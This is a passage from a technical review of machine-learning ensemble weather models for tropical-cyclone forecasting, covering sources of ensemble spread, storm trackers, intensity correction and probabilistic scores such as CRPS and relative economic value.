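| Starting states and sampling noise | 1.6 | 10.3 |
| Sampling noise only | 1.0 | 8.7 |
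| Starting states only | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Starting states only, enlarged to be right at 5 days | 2.2 | 10.3 |
| Sampling noise, with the starting variance counted twice | 2.0 | 11.8 |

Leaving out the starting error reduces the spread at five days by only 16 per cent, because the noise from the early steps has had nearly as long to grow, while leaving out the noise reduces it by 45 per cent. Larger starting perturbations can make up for the missing noise, but the ensemble is then too wide on the first day. The model does not include the limit that errors eventually reach, so it does not apply to the end of a 15-day forecast.

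In a real diffusion model, the two sources of uncertainty overlap. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) points out that GenCast's noise at each 12-hour step represents both model error and the chaotic growth of errors within that step. The noise probably also represents some of the starting error. ERA5 states contain analysis errors, so two situations that look alike in ERA5 may have been different in reality and developed differently. The network learns that range of outcomes as part of its probability distribution for the next 12 hours, so perturbing the starting state as well can count the same error twice.

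### GenCast's tests of the starting state

Price and colleagues tried four ways of starting the ensemble:

| Starting states | Difference between members at the start | Finding for GenCast |
|---|---|---|
| One ERA5 analysis for all members | None | Works nearly as well as the best option |
| Members of ERA5's ensemble of data assimilations (EDA) | Each has its own analysis | Lower-quality analyses, and usually too little spread |
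| ERA5 analysis plus EDA perturbations | Each adds one EDA member's departure from the EDA average | Best beyond the shortest lead times |
| The same, plus smooth random perturbations | An extra random pattern for each member | Lower skill unless the extra patterns are very small |

GenCast's published forecasts start from the analysis plus perturbations from ERA5's ensemble of data assimilations (EDA). The EDA has half the resolution of ERA5 and only nine perturbed members and a control, so a 50-member ensemble has to use each perturbation several times. Members that start from the same state diverge only because of the sampling noise.

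When all GenCast members started from the same analysis, the CRPS and the error of the ensemble average stayed within about 2 per cent of the standard version's, and GenCast still scored better than ENS on 97 per cent of the CRPS comparisons. Most of its spread therefore comes from the noise. However, the ensemble had somewhat too little spread from about the third day onwards, so the noise does not account for all of the error in the starting analysis. The test scored global weather fields, not storm positions, which depend on the steering flow around a few storms.

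On the first day, identical starts instead gave the better match between spread and error. Price and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which treats a single analysis as the truth and so favors an ensemble that ignores starting uncertainty. Double counting would produce the same pattern, and the test cannot separate the two explanations.

The extra random perturbations were smooth patterns about 1,200 kilometres across, added to wind, temperature and the height of the pressure levels, with an amplitude of 8.5 per cent of a typical six-hour change. They made an ensemble from the deterministic model GraphCast more skilful, especially at longer lead times, which fits the fourth row of the simple model. GraphCast has no other source of randomness, so the perturbations stand in for the model error it leaves out. GenCast already samples that error, so the perturbations made its members differ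 too much and reduced its skill at all but the smallest amplitudes.

### How the spread grows

Small errors in the real atmosphere grow fastest in thunderstorms and then spread to larger scales. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compared this growth over five days in 50-member ensembles started on 26 June 2021, using winds at a height of about 5.5 kilometres. At wavelengths near 400 kilometres, GenCast's spread was already about as large as ENS's at the first forecast step and had little room to grow further. At wavelengths of 4,000 kilometres and more, which matter most for the steering flow, its spread grew at about the same rate as ENS's.

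GenCast's sampling thus produces small-scale differences immediately, whereas in a physical model they have to grow over time. This may do little harm to storm-track forecasts if the large-scale differences are right. However, the evidence comes from one starting date, and an earlier test of GenCast by Kim and colleagues found too little growth at the very largest and smallest scales. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a summary of that test, also describes a grainy texture in GenCast's winds where the jet stream should have crisp edges.

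### Perturbing a deterministic model

A deterministic network gives identical forecasts from identical starting states. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) confirmed this for Pangu-Weather, whose ensemble spread stayed at zero when the starting state was not perturbed. The spread of a perturbed ensemble grew noticeably faster when the network ran with less precise arithmetic, because rounding errors acted as small random perturbations at every step.

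All the useful spread of such an ensemble has to come from well-chosen starting perturbations. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *A Synergistic Approach*, looked for them with the deterministic model FuXi. Their method finds the change δx to the starting state x₀ that maximises

‖M(x₀ + δx) − M(x₀)‖, subject to ‖δx‖ ≤ ε

where M is FuXi's forecast 12 hours ahead and ε limits the energy of the change. The search then repeats for the strongest pattern at right angles to those already found. ECMWF's singular vectors follow the same idea with a linear version of the model, whereas this method uses the full network and computes the necessary gradients through it. Adding and subtracting 15 such patterns gives 30 members, and the unperturbed forecast makes 31. For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, the patterns were strongest in the spiral rain bands that bordered the subtropical high, a plausible place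 for a small error to alter the track.

Li and colleagues compared this ensemble with the 51-member ENS in 91 forecasts of 62 storms in the western North Pacific and North Atlantic between 2018 and 2023. The error of its members' average position was up to 32 per cent lower than that of ENS, and its track CRPS was up to 29 per cent lower. Both differences were significant at the 10 per cent level at lead times from 36 to 120 hours. The ensemble's probabilities that a storm would strike a given area were about as accurate as those of ENS, but they separated strikes from misses slightly less well.

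FuXi started from 12-hour forecasts based on ERA5 rather than from ERA5 itself, so its starting states contained no observations from after the starting time. But the comparison was between two complete systems, and FuXi's own accuracy may explain much of the gain. The method also measures growth in a region around the storm's whole track. If that is the track later observed, the perturbations use information that forecasters would not have had.

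The spread of the FuXi ensemble fell below its error at longer lead times, consistent with the simple model for an ensemble that does not represent model error. Li and colleagues attribute this to FuXi's training on squared error, which smooths the forecasts and limits how far the members can separate. They propose perturbing the model during the forecast as well as at the start.

### Splitting the spread into parts

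Some learned ensembles represent model uncertainty by varying the network. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) describes two methods that need little computation. One switches off random parts of the network for each member, and the other combines separately trained networks. Early weather ensembles of both kinds had too little spread.

Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, built a system, Pangu-Bayes, that varies the network and the atmospheric state separately. Its network weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, and the system draws eight complete sets of weights. A smaller network looks at the two latest states and generates random changes to the current one, and it does this again at every six-hour step. Six series of such changes for each of the eight sets of weights give 48 members. The variance of any forecast quantity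 Y then splits exactly into two parts:

Var(Y) = E_θ[ Var_η(Y | θ) ] + Var_θ( E_η[Y | θ] )

Here θ stands for the weights and η for the changes to the state. The first part is the average spread among members with the same weights, and the second is the spread between the averages for different weights. The estimate of the second part is somewhat too high because an average over six random series still varies by chance. If the series are independent, the excess is about a sixth of the first part.

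Hu and colleagues tested the system on 90 tropical cyclones from 2023 and compared it with systems including ENS, GenCast and WeatherNext Cyclones. Its position errors were 51.6 per cent lower and its track CRPS 56.9 per cent lower, averaged over the comparison systems and lead times up to five days. WeatherNext Cyclones is a generative system from Google DeepMind that does not use diffusion and starts all its members from one unperturbed analysis.

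These margins probably overstate the advantage. Pangu-Bayes started from ERA5 at midnight and noon UTC, and Price and colleagues note that these states draw on observations from up to nine hours after the starting time. ENS starts with much less information from after its starting time. The averages also combine strong and weak competing systems, and wherever a system lost track of a storm, the comparison substituted a forecast based on the storm's initial state. In a separate test on global weather, where the learned systems all started from operational analyses, GenCast and the design behind WeatherNext Cyclones generally had lower errors than Pangu-Bayes at medium and long lead times.

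Hu and colleagues compared members that varied only the state with members that varied only the weights, to see which part of the spread helps with which forecast. The comparison was possible for 88 of the cyclones. Varying the state gave the lower track error in at least one forecast for 69 of them, and varying the weights gave the lower error in storm strength in at least one forecast for 58. Each criterion is easy to meet by chance. If both methods were equally good, a storm with only two independent forecasts would have a 75% chance of meeting it.

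In 37 cyclones, both patterns appeared in the same forecast. In those forecasts, varying the state reduced the position error by 29 per cent relative to varying the weights, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cases based on their results. Varying the weights had a small advantage in predicting strength, averaging 2.5 per cent over four measures.

The members with different weights were more widely spread in position, but their track forecasts were worse, so a larger spread does not prove that an ensemble represents uncertainty better. In forecasts of Typhoon Mawar from 26 May 2023, the members with varied states turned east earlier and stayed closer to the real path. They also differed in how far west the subtropical high extended, which can change a storm's track.

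The labels "state" and "model" do not identify the causes of the error, because training adjusts both parts together so that the combined ensemble fits the observed weather. Random changes to the state at every step can compensate for faults in the network. Joint training should limit double counting, but how the uncertainty is divided between the two parts depends on the design. The ensemble also misses some uncertainty because all members share one network architecture and one set of training data.

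*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, November 2026) shows that the two kinds of error can readily stand in for each other. Vonich and Hakim searched for changes to GraphCast's starting state that made a ten-day forecast match ERA5, and then for small changes to its weights that did the same. Over 36 starting dates, each kind of change on its own and every mixture they tried improved the forecast by a similar amount.

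In Vonich and Hakim's earlier work, corrected starting states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86 per cent on average. The same states cut Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21 per cent, so much of the correction had made up for faults specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, and otherwise changed only the weights. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 to 10 per cent. A second model can therefore help to separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model, which the spread of a single system cannot do.

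### Other ways to build the rollout

At each step, ArchesWeatherGen uses a deterministic network to predict the average next state. A flow-matching network then samples the difference between that prediction and the real weather, which restores the detail that averaging removes. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) describes the model's step as 24 hours, so a 15-day forecast takes 15 steps.

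*Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) ran a version of the model for 45 simulated years, about 16,500 steps, in nine hours on one chip. The ensemble members differed only in their sampling noise, whereas members of the deterministic version had to start from slightly different states. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of learned climate models, this version used daily averages and received prescribed monthly conditions. Prescribed conditions help keep a simulation from drifting, so the run is weaker evidence that ordinary weather forecasts are stable.

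Latent diffusion reduces computation by sampling compressed weather states. An encoder network shrinks each state to a much smaller set of numbers, the diffusion model works on those, and a decoder network restores the full fields. *LaDCast* (Zhuang and Duraisamy, 2025) introduced the first global ensemble system based on latent diffusion, with hourly forecasts. *Marchuk* (2026) reuses LaDCast's encoder and decoder, which compress the fields about 64-fold in space, but replaces diffusion with flow matching. It generates four days at a time and reaches 30 days in eight passes.

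*PuYun-LDM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that compressed weather data are difficult for a diffusion model to learn at a resolution as fine as 0.25 degrees. Image generators ease this problem with large pre-trained vision models, but weather has no general equivalent. The detail lost in compression could matter more than usual for tropical storms, because a storm's core covers only a few grid points.

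Other models vary the noise level with lead time. Rühling Cachay, Aittala and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidated Rolling Diffusion Models for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, denoise several future states together in a sliding window. In a window of four, the nearest state has the least noise and the farthest is almost pure noise. A few denoising steps clean the nearest state fully and the others partly. The model outputs the clean state, moves the other three forward one place and adds a new state of pure noise at the end. This keeps the distant future uncertain while the model settles the near future, and it lets neighbouring states influence each other before either is final. A separate next-step model supplies the first window.

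Rühling Cachay and colleagues compared this method with next-step diffusion of GenCast's type, using the same 1.5-degree data and a closely matched setup. The rolling method had better skill and calibration, and it came close to ENS at medium and long lead times. Training took five days on four GPUs. The comparison covered global weather fields on a grid too coarse to resolve storm cores, so it does not show whether joint denoising would also improve tracks. *Tyche* (2026) keeps the step-by-step rollout but shortens sampling with a flow model that needs only one network evaluation per forecast step.

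## Turning simulated weather into storm tracks and probabilities

For each ensemble member, GenCast produces 84 fields at each of 30 time steps, but storm positions are not among them. A tropical storm appears in the fields as a dip in sea-level pressure with strong winds around it. A separate program, called a tracker, finds the dip at each step and joins the positions into a track. The ensemble's storm-track probabilities therefore depend on the tracker's rules as well as on the weather model.

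### Finding the storms

Price and colleagues used TempestExtremes, an open-source program that finds and follows weather features in gridded data, in the version described in *TempestExtremes v2.1* (Ullrich, Zarzycki and colleagues, 2021). The program first detects possible tropical-storm centres in each map separately, then links them through time.

Detection starts with every local minimum of sea-level pressure. The program discards a minimum if a deeper one lies within 6 degrees of arc, or about 670 kilometres. Around each remaining minimum, the pressure must rise by at least 2 hPa in every direction within 5.5 degrees, which excludes open troughs. (The 2023 account of GenCast gives this rise as 200 hPa. It must mean 200 pascals, or 2 hPa, because even the deepest storms on record are only about 140 hPa below normal pressure.)

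Many mid-latitude low-pressure systems would pass these tests, so the program also checks for a warm core. Condensing water vapour heats the air above the centre of a tropical storm, whereas a mid-latitude low usually has cold air there. Warm air expands, so the layer between the 500 hPa and 300 hPa pressure levels is thicker over a warm core. The thickness must peak near the pressure minimum and fall by 58.8 m²/s² in every direction within 6.5 degrees. Dividing by gravitational acceleration gives 6 metres, which corresponds to a layer about 0.4°C warmer than its surroundings.

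The linking stage joins centres in successive maps if they are close enough, and then removes tracks that are too short, too weak or in the wrong place.

| Rule | Default, for six-hour steps | Price and colleagues, for 12-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Longest move between steps | 8° (890 km) | 12° (1,330 km) |
| Longest time between detections | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Shortest lifetime | 54 hours | 54 hours |
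| Steps that must have wind above 10 m/s, ground below 150 m and a latitude within 50° of the equator | 10 | 5 |

The wind threshold is below the 34 knots (17.5 metres per second) at which a tropical depression becomes a tropical storm, because winds on a 28-kilometre grid are weaker than real ones. The limit on ground height helps remove false minima over mountains, where sea-level pressure has to be extrapolated.

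The default settings in TempestExtremes were chosen so that tracks from six-hourly reanalyses match the observed storms in IBTrACS. Price and colleagues changed only the two settings that depend most directly on the time step. They picked the 12-degree limit by eye. A smaller limit cut off fast-moving storms, and a larger one let tracks jump between storms. They used the same settings for GenCast and ENS, and kept only every second step of the ENS forecasts so that both had 12-hour steps.

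Other users use different settings. E3SM's *Tropical Cyclones analysis with TempestExtremes*, a guide from a US climate-modelling project, sets the pressure rise at 3 hPa within 4 degrees. TCTrack's *Tempest Extremes*, the documentation of another software package, also requires a track's two ends to be at least 8 degrees apart, which would remove a storm that stayed nearly still.

The minimum lifetime can exclude real storms near the start and end of a forecast. A storm that dies a day after the forecast begins has too short a track to qualify, even if it has existed for a week. Price and colleagues solved this by adding ten days of analyses to the start of each forecast before running the tracker. A storm that forms near the end can also have too short a track, but no later data exist to extend it, so the researchers reported storm results only up to nine days ahead.

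### From tracks to probabilities

Price and colleagues divided the globe into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. A cell's track probability at a given time is the share of ensemble members with a storm centre in it. If 12 of 50 members have a centre in a cell at noon on Tuesday, its track probability at that time is 24 per cent. Because of sampling error, if the model's true probability were 24 per cent, estimates from independent sets of 50 members would typically differ from it by about six percentage points.

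Cell size also affects track probability. Price and colleagues chose one-degree cells, 111 kilometres across at the equator, because that is close to 120 kilometres, a common radius for the related measure called strike probability. But a circle with a radius of 120 kilometres has 3.7 times the area of such a cell, so the same ensemble gives higher strike probabilities than track probabilities.

Someone living in the cell is more likely to ask whether the storm will come at all. Suppose 12 of 50 members have a centre there at noon on Tuesday, nine at midnight and five at noon on Wednesday, so the three maps show 24, 18 and 10 per cent. The chance of a centre in the cell at any of these times could be as low as 24 per cent, if the later members are all among the first 12, or as high as 52 per cent, if no member appears twice. The tracks show which members appear more than once. If four slow-moving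 storms each appear in two of the maps and the others in only one, 22 different members reach the cell, and the probability is 44 per cent.

Even this count can be too low when the steps are 12 hours apart, because a storm moving at five metres per second covers 216 kilometres in that time and can cross the whole cell between two steps. The calculation therefore has to include the path between positions. WindBorne's *About the Tropical Cyclone Tracker* describes how the company does this for landfalls in the 128-member ensemble of its weather model, WeatherMesh-6. The tracker finds where each member's path crosses a detailed coastline and interpolates the time, wind and pressure at that point. It counts crossings of the same land mass within 20 miles of each other as one, so a storm that follows a coast does not produce dozens of landfalls.

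WindBorne also draws a forecast cone from whole tracks. It puts a band around each member's track that widens with lead time, and gives each place a weight that decreases with distance from the track. The cone covers places where the weights add up to at least 20 per cent of the full ensemble, so its width changes with the spread of the members.

### The mean track and its limits

The ensemble-mean track is the average of the members' storm positions at each lead time. WindBorne reports that averaging the members' pressure maps before locating the storm blurs it and gives a measurably worse track.

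Members lose the storm at different times, as it dies over land, turns into a mid-latitude system or becomes too weak for the tracker to detect. Price and colleagues therefore keep the mean track only while at least half the members have the storm. If 30 of 50 members turn the storm north, to a position 300 kilometres right of its present heading, and 20 take it 300 kilometres to the left, the mean is 60 kilometres to the right. If 24 of the northern storms then die over land, 26 members remain and the mean is about 160 kilometres to the left. The mean shifts about 220 kilometres even if no member's storm moves relative to the heading. When two more storms disappear, only 24 members remain and the mean track ends.

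The one-half rule limits this distortion but does not remove it, and the threshold is a matter of judgement. WindBorne requires only 30 per cent of its members and applies the test hour by hour, so its mean track can have gaps.

A mean track is also misleading when the members split into two groups, because it runs between them. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, does not reveal the split. If half the members are 200 kilometres to the left of the storm's present heading and half are 200 kilometres to the right, the standard deviation is 200 kilometres. It would be the same for a single bell-shaped group with 38 per cent of its members within 100 kilometres of the mean.

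Forecasters can instead sort the tracks into groups and give each group's average path and share of the members. *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (2026) cites one method that automatically detects separating tracks and another that clusters the tracks of a Chinese regional ensemble.

### Jumps and missed storms

Long time steps make it easier for the tracker to confuse two storms. If a storm fails the detection tests at one step, the tracker may continue its track with a neighbouring storm. Any neighbour in the same map is at least 6 degrees away, because the program discards closer ones. With six-hour steps, a track can jump only to a storm between about 6 and 8 degrees away, but with 12-hour steps the range extends to 12 degrees. Price and colleagues found such a merged track in a forecast of Hurricane Dorian in 2019, but report that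 such cases were rare.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* introduced the functional generative network (FGN), the one-pass design behind WeatherNext Cyclones. FGN normally uses six-hour steps. A version with 12-hour steps had larger errors in its mean tracks, which the paper attributes partly to more tracker jumps, though some of the difference may come from the network itself. The 12-hour version still had lower errors than GenCast from two days ahead, so the tracker explains only part of FGN's advantage over GenCast. Models that predict storm positions directly don't need a tracker.

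The tracker also misses storms that are too weak in the fields. Price and colleagues ran it on two sets of analyses of the same 2019 weather. It found an average of 1.51 storms per time step in ERA5 and 1.85, or 23 per cent more, in ECMWF's sharper operational analyses.

Each storm the tracker misses in a forecast lowers the track probability. Suppose it loses a weak storm in 15 of 50 ensemble members, and the storm passes through a given cell in 12 of the other 35. The track probability for that cell is 24 per cent, or 34 per cent if only the members that still have a storm are counted. If the storm dissipated in the simulation in those 15 members, 24 per cent is the right figure. If it only became too faint for the tracker to detect, 24 per cent is probably too low.

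To score track probabilities, Price and colleagues used tracks from each model's own kind of analysis as the truth. This keeps differences between trackers out of the comparison, but a real storm too weak to detect in both the forecast and the analysis then counts as a correct forecast of no storm.

### Correcting a storm's strength

When the tracker does find a storm, the storm's winds are often too weak. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), an ECMWF article from August, attributes this problem in AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, to a quarter-degree grid that is too coarse to resolve a storm's inner core and to deterministic training that smooths out the strongest winds. GenCast, a diffusion model, avoids the smoothing but has the same grid spacing.

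*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AIFS's single forecast on 70 storms from 2025. The forecast maximum wind was wrong by 28.9 knots on average and too low by 28.8 knots on average. Because these figures are nearly equal, almost every forecast was too weak. An error this consistent is relatively easy to correct.

The correction, also called AIFS-TC, adds a learned adjustment to the maximum wind and central pressure but leaves the forecast fields and the track unchanged. Decision trees contribute 60 per cent of the adjustment, using 112 quantities derived mainly from the forecast. A neural network contributes the rest, using patches of the forecast fields around the storm and some of the same quantities. Both were trained on storms from 2016 to 2024, with double weight on cases of rapid intensification, a rise in wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. One scientist directed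 the project in plain language, and an AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours.

The table gives average errors in maximum wind, in knots, for 2025 forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. FNV3 is a Google DeepMind model trained specifically for tropical cyclones.

| Storms | AIFS | AIFS-TC | FNV3 | Official NHC forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | none issued |
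| North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification in those two basins | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The differences between the last three columns are not statistically significant. The ECMWF article gives about 23 knots for AIFS-TC in rapid intensification, slightly higher than the study's figure. The official forecasts are at a small disadvantage because the NHC issues them before the two models' output is available. All three were still too low by about 20 knots on average in rapid intensification.

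AIFS-TC can correct only storms that a tracker has already found, so it cannot help with those too weak to detect. It also gives a single value for each storm, with no uncertainty range. ECMWF has tried a prototype on its learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, for Hurricane Fausto in July 2026, and plans to train a version for ensembles.

### Storms that have not yet formed

A forecast may begin before a storm exists. Some members then develop one, possibly in different places and at different times, while others do not. Price and colleagues show this for Typhoon Halong in 2019, whose long-range forecast tracks begin at scattered points. Track probability still works in such cases because it counts any storm centre in a cell, whichever storm it belongs to. Computing a mean track requires deciding which members' new storms are the same one. The tests of GenCast's mean track avoid this problem by including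 only members whose storm starts within 100 kilometres of the real one, so they do not measure how well the model forecasts storm formation.

The forecasting service WindBorne compares each ensemble member's track with the storms that weather agencies are following, and assigns it to the nearest one within a distance that grows with lead time. Tracks without a match keep an internal label until an agency names a storm that fits them. WindBorne reports a storm's formation time as the first hour at which any matched member develops it. A single member that develops the storm early can set that time, so it is the earliest plausible start and usually comes before the average one.

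## Scoring an ensemble of tracks

If an ensemble gives a storm a 24 per cent chance of reaching a certain place, that one storm cannot prove the forecast wrong, whether or not it arrives. A single storm can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent. To check a 24 per cent forecast, researchers have to collect many forecasts with about that probability and count how often the storm arrived. Even for a perfectly reliable model, chance typically makes the observed frequency differ from 24 per cent by about ten percentage points after 20 independent forecasts and by about two points after 400.

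Forecasts of one storm started 12 hours apart are not independent because they share much of the same weather, so a season contains far fewer separate tests than forecasts. To allow for this when comparing two models, Price and colleagues resample the year's forecasts 10,000 times in blocks of consecutive starting times and recompute the difference in score each time. They call the difference significant only if the resulting 95 per cent confidence interval excludes zero.

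Case studies of single storms are still common. *Tianmu-TC* (2026), which describes a generative model for tropical storms, compares that model's 50-member ensembles with GenCast's for Typhoon Atsani, which turned sharply near southern Taiwan. GenCast's members spread widely and covered the observed position in several forecasts but not all. The paper presents its own model's narrower spread as an improvement, but one typhoon is not enough to tell whether GenCast's spread was too wide or the new model's was too narrow.

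### Errors of position

The formula for track error, d, measures distance along the Earth's surface:

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here r is the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres), φ₁ and φ₂ are the two latitudes, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. For an ensemble, mean track error usually means the error of the members' average position, averaged over many forecasts. This is smaller than the members' average error. Suppose three members place a storm 100 kilometres left of its present heading, directly on it, and 100 kilometres right of it, and the real storm ends up 50 kilometres to the right. The average position is wrong by 50 kilometres, but the members are wrong by 83 kilometres on average.

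In a large, perfectly calibrated ensemble, a member's typical (root-mean-square) position error is about 41 per cent larger than that of the average position. Comparing an ensemble average with a single deterministic forecast therefore favours the ensemble. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this advantage in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the paper on WeatherNext Cyclones, but defend the comparison on the grounds that forecasters routinely use ensemble averages this way.

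Track error can also be split by direction. If α is the angle between the storm's heading and the line from the observed to the forecast position, then

along-track error = d cos α, cross-track error = d sin α

A positive along-track error means the forecast storm is too far ahead, and a positive cross-track error means it is too far right. With d = 100 kilometres and α = 60 degrees, the forecast is 50 kilometres ahead and 87 kilometres to the right. Along-track error mostly affects the predicted time of arrival, and cross-track error mostly affects the predicted place. Averaging the signed errors over many storms shows systematic bias, such as moving storms too slowly, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging the absolute errors avoids this cancellation but doesn't show the direction of any bias.

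### CRPS and the energy score

Mean track error ignores the spread of the members. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) includes it. For M members x₁ to x_M and an observed value y,

CRPS = (1/M) Σₘ |xₘ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σₘ Σₙ |xₘ − xₙ|

The first term is the members' average error. The second is half the average distance between members, including each member's zero distance from itself. In the example with members at −100, 0 and 100 kilometres and the storm at 50, the first term is (150 + 50 + 50)/3 = 83.3. The distances between members are 100, 100 and 200, and each counts twice, so the second term is 800/(2 × 9) = 44.4. Subtracting it from the first gives a CRPS of 38.9 kilometres. A single forecast at 0 has a second term of zero and scores 50, so the ensemble scores better even though its average position is the same.

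The subtraction is needed to make the score proper. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) calls a score proper if its expected value is best when the forecast distribution matches the true one. The average error of the members is not proper. For the storm that goes 200 kilometres right with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise 200 kilometres left, an ensemble whose members all go right has an expected error of 0.3 × 400 = 120 kilometres. An ensemble with 70 per cent of its members going right and 30 per cent left has an expected error of 168 kilometres, so it scores worse even though it matches the true probabilities. Subtracting half the average distance between members, which is zero for the first ensemble and 84 kilometres for the second, changes their scores to 120 and 84, so the second scores better.

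A small ensemble scores slightly worse than a large one drawn from the same distribution. The "fair" version of CRPS corrects for this by replacing 2M² with 2M(M − 1), which estimates the score of an infinite ensemble. In the three-member example it gives 16.7 instead of 38.9. For a calibrated ensemble, the ordinary score is on average (M + 1)/M times the fair one, or 2 per cent higher with 50 members. Price and colleagues use the ordinary version because GenCast's members share a small set of starting perturbations, which the fair version would treat as unlimited. Alet and colleagues use the fair one, so the two papers' scores are not directly comparable.

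A storm position has two dimensions. The energy score extends CRPS by replacing absolute differences with distances:

ES = E‖x − y‖ − ½ E‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the forecast. Suppose the three members again lie in a line across the storm's path, but the real storm is 50 kilometres ahead of the middle one instead of 50 kilometres to its right. The error of the mean track is still 50 kilometres, but the energy score rises from 39 to 47 because the members did not spread in the direction of the error.

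### Spread against error

In a perfect ensemble the real storm behaves like one more member. Its typical distance from the ensemble average should then match the spread of the members. Price and colleagues measure this with

spread² = average over forecasts of (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ ‖xₘ − x̄‖²

error² = average over forecasts of ‖y − x̄‖²

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) · spread/error

where x̄ is the ensemble average. (They apply it to weather fields, one value at a time; for storm positions the same formula uses distances.) The square root corrects for ensemble size. If each member has variance σ² and the truth does too, the average of M members has a variance of σ²/M of its own, so the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/M). The correction is 1 per cent for 50 members and 15 per cent for three. Alet and colleagues instead subtract the extra variance from the squared error, after projecting the positions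 onto a flat plane that touches the Earth at the observed centre.

A spread-to-error ratio below 1 suggests that an ensemble has too little spread, or is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 suggests that it has too much. A systematic position error also lowers the ratio, because it increases the error but not the spread. In *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction*, the spread of three physics-based ensembles grew more slowly than their error. The gap was small for ECMWF's ensemble through much of the short and medium range and larger for the American and British ensembles.

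The precision of the ratio depends on the number of storms, because each storm gives only one observed track, however many members the ensemble has. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) used a learned ensemble with 7,424 members for each starting date, enough to estimate the spread almost exactly. The track spread grew from 40–50 kilometres at the start to 500–550 kilometres after seven days, and the ratio stayed near 0.9. At most lead times, the 95 per cent confidence interval still included 1.

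A poor forecast can also have a good ratio. The table uses the storm with two equally likely futures, 200 kilometres left and right, and assumes very large ensembles.

| Ensemble | Mean track error | CRPS | Spread-to-error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the members on each side | 200 km | 100 km | 1 |
| Bell curve centred midway, standard deviation 200 km | 200 km | 120 km | 1 |
| All members midway | 200 km | 200 km | 0 |

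All three ensembles have the same mean track error. The spread-to-error ratio identifies the ensemble without spread but, like the standard deviation, does not distinguish a split ensemble from a bell-shaped one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) ranks all three correctly.

Errors in two directions can also cancel in the ratio. Suppose real storms typically miss the ensemble average by 200 kilometres along the track and 100 across it, while the members spread by 100 along and 200 across. The total error and total spread are both 224 kilometres, so the ratio is 1, but the ensemble has half the spread it needs in timing and twice what it needs in direction. Separate ratios for the two directions would reveal this. Hu and colleagues draw an ellipse around each forecast's members to show the main direction of their spread, but checking whether that direction is right requires a comparison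 with many observed positions. Earlier work cited in *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* found too little along-track spread in several operational ensembles.

Averaging over storms can similarly hide a mismatch between spread and error. If the spread is 100 kilometres when the error is 200, and 200 when the error is 100, equal numbers of each kind of storm again give a spread-to-error ratio of 1. Yet the ensemble has the smallest spread for the storms it forecasts worst. To detect this, researchers can sort the forecasts by spread and compare spread with error in each group.

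The rank histogram shows calibration in more detail. For each forecast, it records the position of the observed value among the sorted members. With 50 members there are 51 possible ranks, and in a perfect ensemble all are equally likely, so the histogram is flat. A U shape means the truth often falls outside or near the edge of the ensemble, which suggests too little spread. A hump in the middle suggests too much spread, and a peak at one end suggests a bias. Storm positions have no natural order, so for tracks the method ranks them along one direction at a time.

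A forecast can have a flat histogram without being useful. An ensemble drawn at random from all past storms at the same lead time would have one, but it would contain no information about the present storm. CRPS and the energy score are better for ranking models because they reward both calibration and narrow spread.

### Probabilities and decisions

The Brier score rates the probability of an event, such as a storm centre in a given cell:

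Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 24 per cent scores 0.58 if the storm comes and 0.06 if it does not. If the true chance is 24 per cent, the average is 0.18, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting zero and 0.25 for always forecasting 50 per cent. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of a model's score to that of a simple reference, such as the long-term frequency.

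Price and colleagues object that the Brier score gives much of its weight to decisions that hardly matter for disasters, where preparing often makes sense at a low probability. Relative economic value (REV) instead measures how useful a forecast is for a particular decision. Preparing costs C and prevents a loss L if the event happens, so it is worthwhile whenever the event's probability exceeds C/L.

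In a hypothetical set of 1,000 occasions, the storm arrives on 20. Preparing costs C = 1, and being hit unprepared causes a loss of L = 20, so the threshold for preparing is C/L = 5 per cent. A user with a 50-member ensemble therefore prepares when at least three members predict the storm. In this example, the user has 16 hits, 64 false alarms and 4 misses.

- Following the forecast costs (16 + 64) × 1 + 4 × 20 = 160.
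- Without a forecast, the better choice is never to prepare, which costs 20 × 20 = 400. Always preparing costs 1,000.
- With a perfect forecast, the user prepares only 20 times, which costs 20.

REV is the share of the possible savings that the forecast delivers:

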